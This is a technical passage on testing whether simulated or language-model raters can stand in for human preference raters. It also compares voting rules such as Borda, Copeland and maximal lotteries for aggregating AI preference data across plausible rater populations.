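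Running many tests also causes false alarms. If a simulation is perfect and researchers check 20 independent features at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference. Testing each feature at the 0.25% level keeps the overall chance below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to find. When there are thousands of prompts or pairs, researchers more often limit the expected share of false findings among those they report. Okahara and colleagues do this for claims about which of two items is better.

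### Why a failure to reject is not a match

A test that finds no difference may just have too little data to detect one. Rastogi and colleagues compared the results of four European football leagues in two consecutive seasons and found no change in the teams' relative performance (p = 0.971). But two teams in a league meet only twice a season, and the analysis left out draws. Judging from the number of games, only about 170 of some 530 pairs of teams had two decisive games in both seasons. By the same rough calculation as before, the test would reliably detect a change only if the teams' chances of beating each other typically shifted by about 30 percentage points.

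Too much data causes the opposite problem. No simulation is perfect, so a test with a large enough sample will reject it, even if the differences are too small to affect anything.

An equivalence test deals with both problems by reversing the null hypothesis. Researchers first choose a tolerance $\delta$. The null hypothesis is that the real and simulated shares differ by at least $\delta$. Researchers reject it and declare a match if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. They have at most a 5% chance of declaring a match when the true difference is $\delta$ or more. Small samples give wide intervals, which make a match harder to declare. Researchers who require a match on several features don't need to correct for multiple testing, because the simulation has to pass every test.

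### Tying the tolerance to the rule

A reasonable tolerance is too small to change the rule's decision. For Copeland and maximal lotteries, the tolerance depends on the closest relevant majority. In the running example, A beats B by 51 to 49, so an error of just over 1 point in that share would change the winner. For Borda, in the worst case, every error lowers the winner's shares and raises the runner-up's. An error of $\delta$ in every share then narrows the gap between their average scores by $2\delta$, so the tolerance is half the gap. B's average is 0.745 and A's is 0.51, which gives a tolerance of 11.75 points.

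If the real and simulated shares are in fact identical and close to one half, researchers would need about 43,000 answers on that pair from each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the shares agree to within 1 point. To show agreement to within 11.75 points, they would need about 310 from each group. A simulation could therefore be good enough to find the Borda winner even when no affordable test could show that it finds the Copeland winner.

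When a contest is this close, real panels often disagree too. Two panels of 100 people drawn from the running example's population would give the same Copeland result (A ahead, B ahead or a tie) only 44% of the time, although both would almost certainly choose B under Borda. It would be unreasonable to expect simulated raters to match a real panel more often than that. Researchers could instead measure how often a simulated and a real panel choose the same winner across many prompts, and require that rate to be within a few percentage points of the rate for two real panels.

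The choice of rule also determines which features of the simulated preferences must match the real ones. Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries use only pairwise shares, so confusing X with Y would not change their results. It would affect random dictatorship, which depends on first choices. It would also matter if developers offered users both A and C, because everyone in X would get their favourite but only two thirds of raters in Y would. For methods like these, and for max-min training over groups, a simulation must match more than the pairwise shares.

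An average tolerance over all pairs can be misleading when there are many responses. Makur and Singh show that, with $n$ responses, a typical departure from Bradley–Terry of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough to make the ranking from their estimated scores differ from the Borda ranking. Their scores come from a different method than standard reward training, which always follows the Borda ranking when each response has its own score. Smaller average errors can therefore change a ranking as the number of responses grows, so a tolerance that is safe for three responses may be too loose for three hundred.

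## Language models as simulated raters

Human data rarely include full preference profiles, so researchers have tried to get the missing answers from language models. A model may correctly predict the majority's choice but misjudge how evenly people split. Even if it gets both right, it may not show which answers belong to the same rater, which a full preference profile requires.

### Turning one model into many raters

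The simplest method is repeated sampling. Researchers ask a model the same question many times, with the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) high enough for its answers to vary, and count each answer as one rater's judgment. They can also ask the model once to estimate what percentage of people would prefer each response.

Even if the percentages are right, they do not describe any particular rater. Suppose we build each simulated rater in the running example by drawing its preference on each pair independently from those percentages. A quarter of the simulated raters then have cyclic preferences, just as when a fresh rater judges each pair. Another quarter rank B, A, C, so half of them have preferences that no real rater has.

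Personas are meant to keep a simulated rater's identity the same across questions. The prompt describes a person by age, sex and nationality, by a statement of values, or by past judgments, and the model answers every question as that person. Researchers can also use a panel of different language models and count each one as a rater.

*PersonalLLM* (2024) builds raters from ten open reward models. Each simulated user has a random set of weights $w_b$ and scores response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

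$$\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b\,R_b(x,y)$$

where $R_b$ is the $b$-th reward model. Every user therefore has a complete ranking of any list of responses, and researchers can create as many users as they like. If all ten reward models favour longer answers, though, so will every user whose weights are all positive.

Researchers draw the weights themselves instead of taking them from real people, and how they draw them can decide which rule looks best. Suppose one reward model scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and another scores them at 0, 2 and 1, like the two groups in the running example. A user who gives the first model weight $w$ and the second $1-w$ prefers A to B only if $w$ is above 2/3, and A to C only if it is above 1/3. If weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third of users rank A, B, C, a third B, A, C, and a third B, C, A. B beats A by two to one, so Borda and Copeland both choose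 B. For the two rules to disagree again, 51% of users would have to lean heavily towards the first model and 49% towards the second.

### Predicting which items divide people

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters with human labels for hate speech, emotions in online posts, and the helpfulness of chatbot responses in HelpSteer2. They measured disagreement as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of raters who choose one of two labels. They calculated this from the human labels and from each model's prediction, then correlated the two across items.

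Asking for a percentage gave better predictions of disagreement than taking ten samples in 95% of 120 matched comparisons, but better predictions of the majority label in only 28%. The prompt put sampling at a disadvantage because it asked each time for the most likely human label. A model that could identify the majority label should then give the same answer ten times, even when raters disagreed. Sampling might have worked better if the prompt had asked the model to answer as one randomly chosen rater.

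The HelpSteer2 results, averaged over model sizes, show the same conflict between the two goals. The models stated percentages and saw no worked examples:

| Type of model | Correlation with human disagreement | F1 score for the majority's choice (1 is perfect) | Average error in the predicted share on divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, answering directly | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary, writing out its reasoning first | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
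| Trained to reason on problems with checkable answers | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Writing out the reasoning improved predictions of disagreement but worsened predictions of the majority. Across all the datasets, the models trained on problems with checkable answers did better than ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons on items that strongly divided raters. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples and found that these models usually assumed every rater would apply the guidelines the same way.

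None of these models predicted disagreement over responses well. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation, although even a perfect model could not reach 1, because a handful of raters gives only a noisy measure of disagreement. On the divided pairs, the minority was always between a third and a half of the raters. Answering 50% every time would have missed by at most 0.17, less than any of the average errors in the table, though nothing in the models' input showed that these pairs were divided. For hate speech, the correlation was 0.36 when ordinary models wrote out their reasoning, twice the HelpSteer2 figure, so results from text labelling may overstate how well models simulate preference raters. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

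Disagreement among several models may be a better guide to human disagreement than one model's estimate. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns fiscal policy. The three researchers and 13 language models each labelled 100 texts per study under the same written rules. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the researchers' average was 0.28, and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

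The models also disagreed with one another much more on texts that split the three researchers. On a scale from 0 (unanimity) to 0.5 (an even split), disagreement among the models was about 0.08 on texts where all three researchers agreed and about 0.25 on texts where they split. A score of 0.25 is roughly equivalent to an 11-to-2 split among 13 models.

By a rough calculation from the reported averages, 60 to 75% of the disagreements between a model and a researcher were on texts that also split the researchers. These made up about a fifth of the texts in the first group of studies and over a third in the second. Some of this concentration is unavoidable, since any answer to a split text contradicts at least one researcher. The models disagreed with a unanimous human verdict on only about 7% of texts in the first group and 10% in the second.

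These results may not apply to comparisons of responses. Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague texts and rules, and when they rewrote the rules for one study, agreement among the researchers (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64. But clearer rules would not settle whether a 53-word answer is better than a 356-word one. In the MultiPref data, a single language model judge named a winner as often on pairs where human raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

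*JudgeProfile* (2026) directly studies comparisons of responses, using panels of 19 to 21 language models. Seven people judged 21 pairs of responses on which the models had disagreed, and the people also disagreed on some of these pairs. But they judged only two other pairs for comparison, too few to show that people disagree more on pairs where models disagree.

### Simulating particular people

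Researchers have to match simulated raters with real ones to find out who disagrees with whom. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) used Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, to simulate the raters of two datasets. One has 1,120 tweets about Brexit, labelled for hate speech by three Muslims or immigrants and three researchers with a Western background. The other has about 4,000 conversations with chatbots, labelled for abuse by eight experts in gender studies.

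The personas agreed with one another too much. On the tweets, the human raters' alpha was 0.35, while the individual personas' alpha ranged from 0.58 at the highest temperature to 0.81 at the lowest. On the conversations, the human raters' alpha was 0.65 and the personas' ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. A high temperature can therefore bring agreement down to the human level, but by adding random answers rather than different points of view.

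The personas also did not correspond to the people they were supposed to represent. In the chatbot data, seven of the eight experts most resembled one persona, a white British woman called Olivia, and the eighth resembled another persona, also a white woman from the UK. The other six personas matched none of the experts. In the Brexit data, a persona described as a male Muslim migrant matched two raters from the Western group.

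Some of the mismatch on the tweets may come from the wording of the question. The published example prompt asks whether a tweet expresses "hate towards Brexit", which is different from asking whether a tweet about Brexit and immigration is hate speech.

A better prompt might not help much if demographic details only weakly predict a person's judgments. Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that a group's average describes its members, and cite evidence that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), a study of design preferences, reports that personas with no features gave answers "remarkably similar" to those of detailed personas.

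*PRISM-X* is the largest test of simulated raters on conversations with language models. It brought back 530 participants from PRISM, who each talked to four models and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. It ranked the models either after reading the participant's four conversations or after holding its own.

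| | Pairs of models ordered as the participant ordered them | Participant's favourite identified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation that read the participant's conversations | 61% | 40% |
| Simulation that held its own conversations | 56% | 32% |
| Participant's own ratings from the same session | About 78% | 69% |

(The first column converts the paper's rank correlations into percentages.)

When *PRISM-X* pooled all the rankings, the simulated scores for the four models had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the human scores. This is limited evidence of agreement because there are only four data points, and the simulation given the real conversations put the top two models in the wrong order, although people barely distinguished between them.

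The individual predictions may contain little information about individuals. Based on the reported odds, the most popular model was the favourite in roughly a third of trials, so always naming it would have done about as well as the simulation that held its own conversations. A simulation can in this way reproduce a population's overall ranking while predicting most members' favourites incorrectly.

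A person's past judgments should reveal more about them than a profile does. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had 32 trained raters compare responses from the HH-RLHF data, with "neutral" as a third option. The raters then watched recordings of their sessions and explained their choices aloud. To simulate a rater, the researchers gave a language model up to eight of that rater's earlier judgments, with or without the explanations.

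The recommended setup, with eight judgments and explanations, raised accuracy from 48% to 58% on harmlessness and from 50% to 56% on helpfulness. Averaged over setups, accuracy was 3 to 4 points higher with examples from the rater being simulated than with examples from other raters, which is good evidence that the model picked up something specific to that rater. But the method did not reliably beat always guessing each rater's most common answer.

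The decisive test in He and colleagues' study used the 20 to 23% of cases in which a rater departed from the consensus. Predicting the consensus is always wrong in these cases, and they are the ones a preference profile most needs to get right. The simulations gave the rater's actual answer in 37% of them for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness, barely better than the 33% expected from random guessing among three possible answers.

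### A test for replacing a human rater

Developers who want a model to stand in for one more rater, not a whole population, can settle for less. Earlier statistical tests for this required the same people to label every item, which rules out datasets such as MultiPref. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove that requirement. Their test needs at least three human labels per item but no record of who gave them:

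1. Draw a random sample of items, with replacement, and three human labels for each.
2. Make a second copy of these labels in which the model's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel, $R_h$, and for the mixed panel, $R_m$.
4. Calculate $R_m-R_h+0.1(1-R_h)$. The last term is a margin that lets disagreement grow by up to 10%.
5. Repeat many times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

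Omar and colleagues first tried this test on simulated data in which every item had a correct label and each rater sometimes replaced it with a random one. With 200 items, 98% of models that made fewer errors than the human raters passed, compared with fewer than 5% of models that made more errors. With 100 items, 88% of the better models passed. The pass rates barely changed when each rater labelled only a few items.

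They then tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with each model's best prompt out of up to five. The second figure is probably too high because it gives each model several chances to pass.

On MultiPref, the human raters' alpha was 0.28. Replacing one label in three with a label from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while using labels from Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12. Most of the other datasets that compare generated outputs had a human alpha below 0.2. Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test for those datasets, since a model that answers at random can start to pass once human alpha falls below 0.1.

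A model that passes preserves what the raters have in common about as well as another rater would, but it may not represent their disagreements. Suppose every pair of responses splits raters 70–30. Two random raters agree 58% of the time, but a model that always sides with the majority agrees with a random rater 70% of the time, so it raises agreement and passes easily. If developers then replaced all the raters with that model, the minority's preferences would disappear from the data. Similarly, in Omar and colleagues' simulations with two groups of raters, models that followed the larger group usually passed, and models that followed the smaller one rarely did when the larger group dominated.

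The test has two variants for people who care about such differences. One runs it separately within each group of raters. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. A model has more chances to fail in 13 tests than in one, so this result alone does not prove that those three models serve Latinx users worse.

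The other variant fails a model that raises agreement too much, so it would catch the model that always sides with the majority. But neither variant of the whole-pool test checks whether one rater's answers could all come from the same person. A simulation that copied a different random person on every question would pass both with enough data, even though half of its "raters" in the running example would match no real person.

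## Comparing rules across several plausible rater populations

Tests like those in the last two sections can rule out some assumptions about raters, but several often remain plausible. Developers then need to know whether the same rule works best for all the remaining populations. Voting researchers have long run simulations to make such comparisons, though their practices vary.

### What simulation studies usually assume

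The 130 papers on rankings that Boehmer and colleagues surveyed came from three artificial intelligence conferences, mostly from 2010 to 2023. Of these papers, 62% used only synthetic data and 14% used only real data. These were the most popular synthetic distributions:

| Distribution | Papers using it | Usual settings | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 54.6% | None needed | Use as a common yardstick, alongside others |
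| Mallows | 28.5% | $\phi$ in equal steps, or one value such as 0.5 or 0.8 | Adjust $\phi$ to the number of candidates |
| Euclidean | 20% | One or two dimensions | Include higher dimensions, such as five |
| Urn | 15.3% | $\alpha$ often between 0.05 and 1 | Keep $\alpha$ fairly low |
| Single-peaked | 9.2% | Walsh's or Conitzer's method | Use both methods |

(In a Euclidean model, voters and candidates are random points in a space, and each voter ranks nearer candidates higher.)

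Election sizes also varied widely. Preference data for language models, with three to five raters and two to nine responses per prompt, resemble what Boehmer and colleagues call small elections, with 2 to 30 voters and 2 to 30 candidates. If a developer samples more responses than there are raters, the closest match is research on recovering a true ranking from a few sources. Papers in that area used impartial culture even more often than the other papers did and rarely used the Mallows model, although that model assumes a true ranking exists.

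Boehmer and colleagues recommend using several data sources, including real ones. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) also argues for variety, because some standard distributions produce quite similar elections. An unrealistic distribution can be worth including too. With one such distribution, finding the winner under a computationally difficult rule took much longer, which tests on the other distributions would not have revealed.

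### Results that change with the distribution

Bentert and Skowron (2019), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, asked how well one can find the Borda or Minimax winner among 50 candidates if each voter ranks only two, five or eight of them. Voters ranked either a random subset or their favourites. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best, so it always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one.

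The simulations used 10 to 1,000 voters, with 500 runs per setting, and measured the chosen candidate's score as a fraction of the true winner's. For Borda, ranking favourites worked better than ranking random subsets under impartial culture and Walsh's single-peaked method, but random subsets worked much better under the one-dimensional Euclidean model and a mixture of three Mallows models. For Minimax, ranking favourites usually worked better but did much worse under the one-dimensional model.

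Borda's results were opposite under two single-peaked distributions, Walsh's and the one-dimensional Euclidean model, so knowing that preferences are single-peaked would not have been enough to choose a method. The likely reason is that Walsh's method puts most voters' favourites near the middle of the axis, so a middle candidate appears in nearly 80% of voters' top-eight lists. The one-dimensional model spreads favourites along the whole axis, so a middle candidate appears in only about 16% of those lists, about as often as any other candidate.

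The experiment compared ways of collecting votes, not Borda with Minimax, but it shows that the two rules need very different amounts of data. A few hundred voters who each compared one random pair usually gave a good approximation to Borda. Minimax needed around 1,000 voters who each ranked eight candidates, or 28,000 comparisons in total. A simulation can therefore make a majority rule look bad only because it has too few comparisons.

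Ianovski and colleagues compared 15 ways of awarding points by rank. In most of their simulations, ten voters chose among up to 100 candidates and one voter could misreport. Judged by the winner's average rank, Borda did best under impartial culture with fewer than 25 candidates. In the one-dimensional model with more than 12 candidates, giving one point to every candidate in a voter's top half did better than Borda. Under a Mallows model with $\phi=0.5$, rules that put most weight on first places did best. If all ten voters had been honest, Borda would have done best every time, because by definition it picks the candidate with the best average rank.

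Some conclusions do hold across distributions. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, trained neural networks to imitate Plurality, Borda and Copeland. Under impartial culture, Mallows, urn and two-dimensional Euclidean preferences alike, the networks usually picked the right winners but often changed their answer when the same votes arrived in a different order.

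### A procedure for choosing a rule

No single source sets out the whole of the following procedure, which combines their advice with the tests described earlier.

1. Choose the rules and the measure of success before running anything.
2. Fit several distributions to real data. *Drawing a Map of Elections* does this by choosing the parameters whose simulated elections are closest, on average, to the real ones.
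3. Discard any distribution that fails the tests on features that matter to the rules or the measure. Impartial culture can stay as a yardstick even if it fails, but its results should not affect the choice.
4. Simulate panels with as many raters and comparisons as the real data will have. Run every rule on the same panels, so that differences between rules do not come from the luck of the draw.
5. Report each rule's result in each population, its average and worst results across populations, and whether the order of the rules changes.

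If one rule does at least as well as the others in every population, developers can choose it without resolving the remaining uncertainty about raters. Otherwise, they have to decide how much weight to give each population. Weighting them equally is simple, but it gives a barely plausible population as much influence as one that fits the data well.

### Two populations that fit the same five raters

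Suppose a panel of five people ranks the responses to a prompt, and three rank them A, B, C while two rank them B, C, A. The running example's population would produce this result 32% of the time. The cycle of three equal groups would produce it only 4% of the time, but 38% of panels from that population would give a result at least as unlikely, so an exact test does not reject it and both populations remain plausible.

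The table gives each rule's result when it uses the population's exact shares, with the average result for random panels of five in brackets. The first and third measures give a rater 1 for their first choice, 0.5 for their second and 0 for their last. The second measure counts only first choices. If responses tie, the policy always produces one of them.

| Measure | Population | Borda | Copeland | Maximal lottery |
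|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility (1, 0.5, 0) | Running example | 0.745 (0.70) | 0.51 (0.62) | 0.51 (0.62) |
| Average utility (1, 0.5, 0) | Cycle | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.50) |
| Average utility (1, 0, 0) | Running example | 0.49 (0.494) | 0.51 (0.500) | 0.51 (0.500) |
| Average utility (1, 0, 0) | Cycle | 0.33 (0.33) | 0.33 (0.33) | 0.33 (0.33) |
| Utility of the worst-off group (1, 0.5, 0) | Running example | 0.50 (0.40) | 0 (0.24) | 0 (0.24) |
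| Utility of the worst-off group (1, 0.5, 0) | Cycle | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.50 (0.11) |

With five raters in the running example, Borda picks B unless at least four of them support A, so it picks B 80% of the time. Copeland and the maximal lottery pick A whenever at least three raters support it, which happens 52% of the time. In the cycle example, 37% of five-rater panels produce a cycle. The lottery then gives the three responses probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, which leaves the worst-off group with 0.3. For all other panels, it picks a single response, and some group gets 0.

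Borda is never worse than the others on the first measure, so someone using that measure can choose it without knowing which population is real. Copeland and the lottery do better on the second measure, though by only 0.006 with five raters. Copeland scores higher on the first measure with five raters than with unlimited data because a small panel often misses the majority's favourite, A, and picks B, which has the higher average utility.

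On the third measure, the order of the rules depends on the population. With five raters and the populations weighted equally, Borda averages 0.20, the lottery 0.18 and Copeland 0.12. The lottery's lowest result is 0.11, while the other two rules can leave a group with nothing, so a developer who wants to avoid the worst outcome would choose the lottery. A developer who weights the populations by how well they explain the five rankings would give the running example 89% of the weight and choose Borda, by 0.35 to 0.23.

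### When the measure picks the rule

When a simulation uses either of the first two measures, the assumed utilities largely determine which rule does best. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for first, second and third place, a response's average utility is its Borda score, so no rule can beat Borda when the shares are known. With utilities of 1, 0 and 0, average utility is the share of first places, which favours A by 51 to 49.

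Let second place be worth $s$, with first place worth 1 and last place 0. In the running example, A's average utility is 0.51 and B's is $0.49+0.51s$, so B is better whenever $s$ exceeds 0.039. A is therefore better on this measure only if raters see almost no difference between their second choice and their last.

Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, work out the best points for each place from assumptions about utilities. If $U_{(k)}$ is a random rater's utility from their $k$-th choice, the rule with the highest expected average utility awards

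$$s_k=\mathbb{E}\big[U_{(k)}\big]$$

points for $k$-th place. To maximise Nash welfare instead, it awards $\mathbb{E}[\log U_{(k)}]$, at least when there are many raters. For three responses, rescaled so that first place gets 1 and last place 0, this gives:

| Assumed utilities | Goal | Points for second place |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Average utility | 1/2 |
| Exponential: most are low, a few are high | Average utility | 1/3 |
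| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Nash welfare | 2/3 |

Only the first row is Borda, though all three rules would choose B in the running example.

The theorem assumes that each rater's utilities come from a distribution that is symmetric across responses, so every ranking is equally likely. This is impartial culture with utilities added. The same points are still best for average utility in other populations if the value of a first, second or last choice doesn't depend on the response or the rater's ranking. That condition fails for the second set of utilities in the section on welfare, where the two groups value their last choices very differently and A is much better than B.

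Measuring utilities would be safer than deriving them from ranks. Brodkey and colleagues did this when they judged policies by people's ratings of coffee. Two people may use the same rating scale differently, but ratings at least make it possible to test the assumption against data. Developers who have only rankings can report how the result changes with $s$.

### Choosing the most consistent rule

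In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) compare rules without assuming a rater distribution. Their method splits the real raters into two groups at random, applies each rule to each group separately, and counts how many pairs of responses the two resulting rankings order differently. A tie in either ranking counts as half a disagreement. It repeats this over many splits and chooses the rule with the fewest disagreements on average.

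In the running example, this strongly favours Borda. If the 100 raters are split into two halves of 50, each half's margin for A over B is an even number of votes, and the two margins add up to 2, so A cannot win in both halves. Copeland therefore never picks the same winner in both. Borda ranks the responses B, A, C in both halves in more than 99% of splits.

With 300 raters in a cycle, 100 in each of three groups, the method favours Copeland only because Copeland ties the three responses. Both halves almost always show the same cycle, so Copeland gives a three-way tie in each, which counts as 1.5 disagreements. Under Borda, all three responses have the same total score across the two halves, so one half's ranking is the reverse of the other's. This gives three disagreements unless there is a tie.

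Consistency is a reasonable goal when raters are trying to identify the same best response. Berker and colleagues found that, on data generated from a known statistical model, their method picked the rule that best estimates the true ranking when it could. But when groups want different things, a rule can keep choosing the same response even though it fails the same people each time, so the method is best used to check the choice made by simulation.

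### Finding the cause of a reversal

When the rules rank differently in two simulations, the simulations may differ in several ways, so the cause is easiest to find by changing one thing at a time.

Rerunning both simulations with the exact population shares tests whether the reversal depends on the number of raters. If the reversal disappears, it came from small panels, and more raters per prompt would help more than a better model of raters.

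In the worked table, a policy facing a tie always produces the same one of the tied responses. If it instead produced them equally often, all three rules would give the worst-off group 0.50 in the cycle when the shares are exact. With five raters, Copeland would give that group 0.19 and the lottery would give it 0.11.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when majority preferences form a cycle, the result of standard reward training depends on which comparisons are in the data. With the same three equal groups of raters, training ranks A first if the data contain only A against B and B against C, but ranks B first if they contain only B against C and C against A.

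If none of these explains the reversal, it comes from the populations themselves. Developers can then turn one population gradually into the other and see where the order changes. The cycle differs from the running example mainly in having a group that ranks C, A, B. This group ranks B last, so Borda's result for the worst-off group falls from 0.50 to 0 as soon as the group exists. Once the group reaches about 1.9% of raters, C beats A and the majorities form a cycle. The lottery then begins to mix responses and overtakes Borda.

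The choice on the third measure therefore depends on whether anyone ranks C, A, B, and on how small a group the developer is willing to ignore. Collecting more data can help answer only the first question. The most useful comparison is B against C, because in either population only raters in the C, A, B group prefer C to B. If a third of raters belonged to that group, there would be only a 4% chance that eight new raters would all prefer B. Comparing A against B would require about 110 raters to distinguish the two populations with similar certainty.

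Ruling out a group as small as 1.9% takes many more raters, about 160, who all prefer B to C. Mistakes make both tasks harder because a single vote for C no longer proves that the group exists. If raters depart from their usual answer 15% of the time, distinguishing the cycle from the running example with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 35 comparisons of B with C, rather than eight. Detecting a group of 1.9% under the same conditions would take thousands of raters, or repeated questions to the people who chose C.
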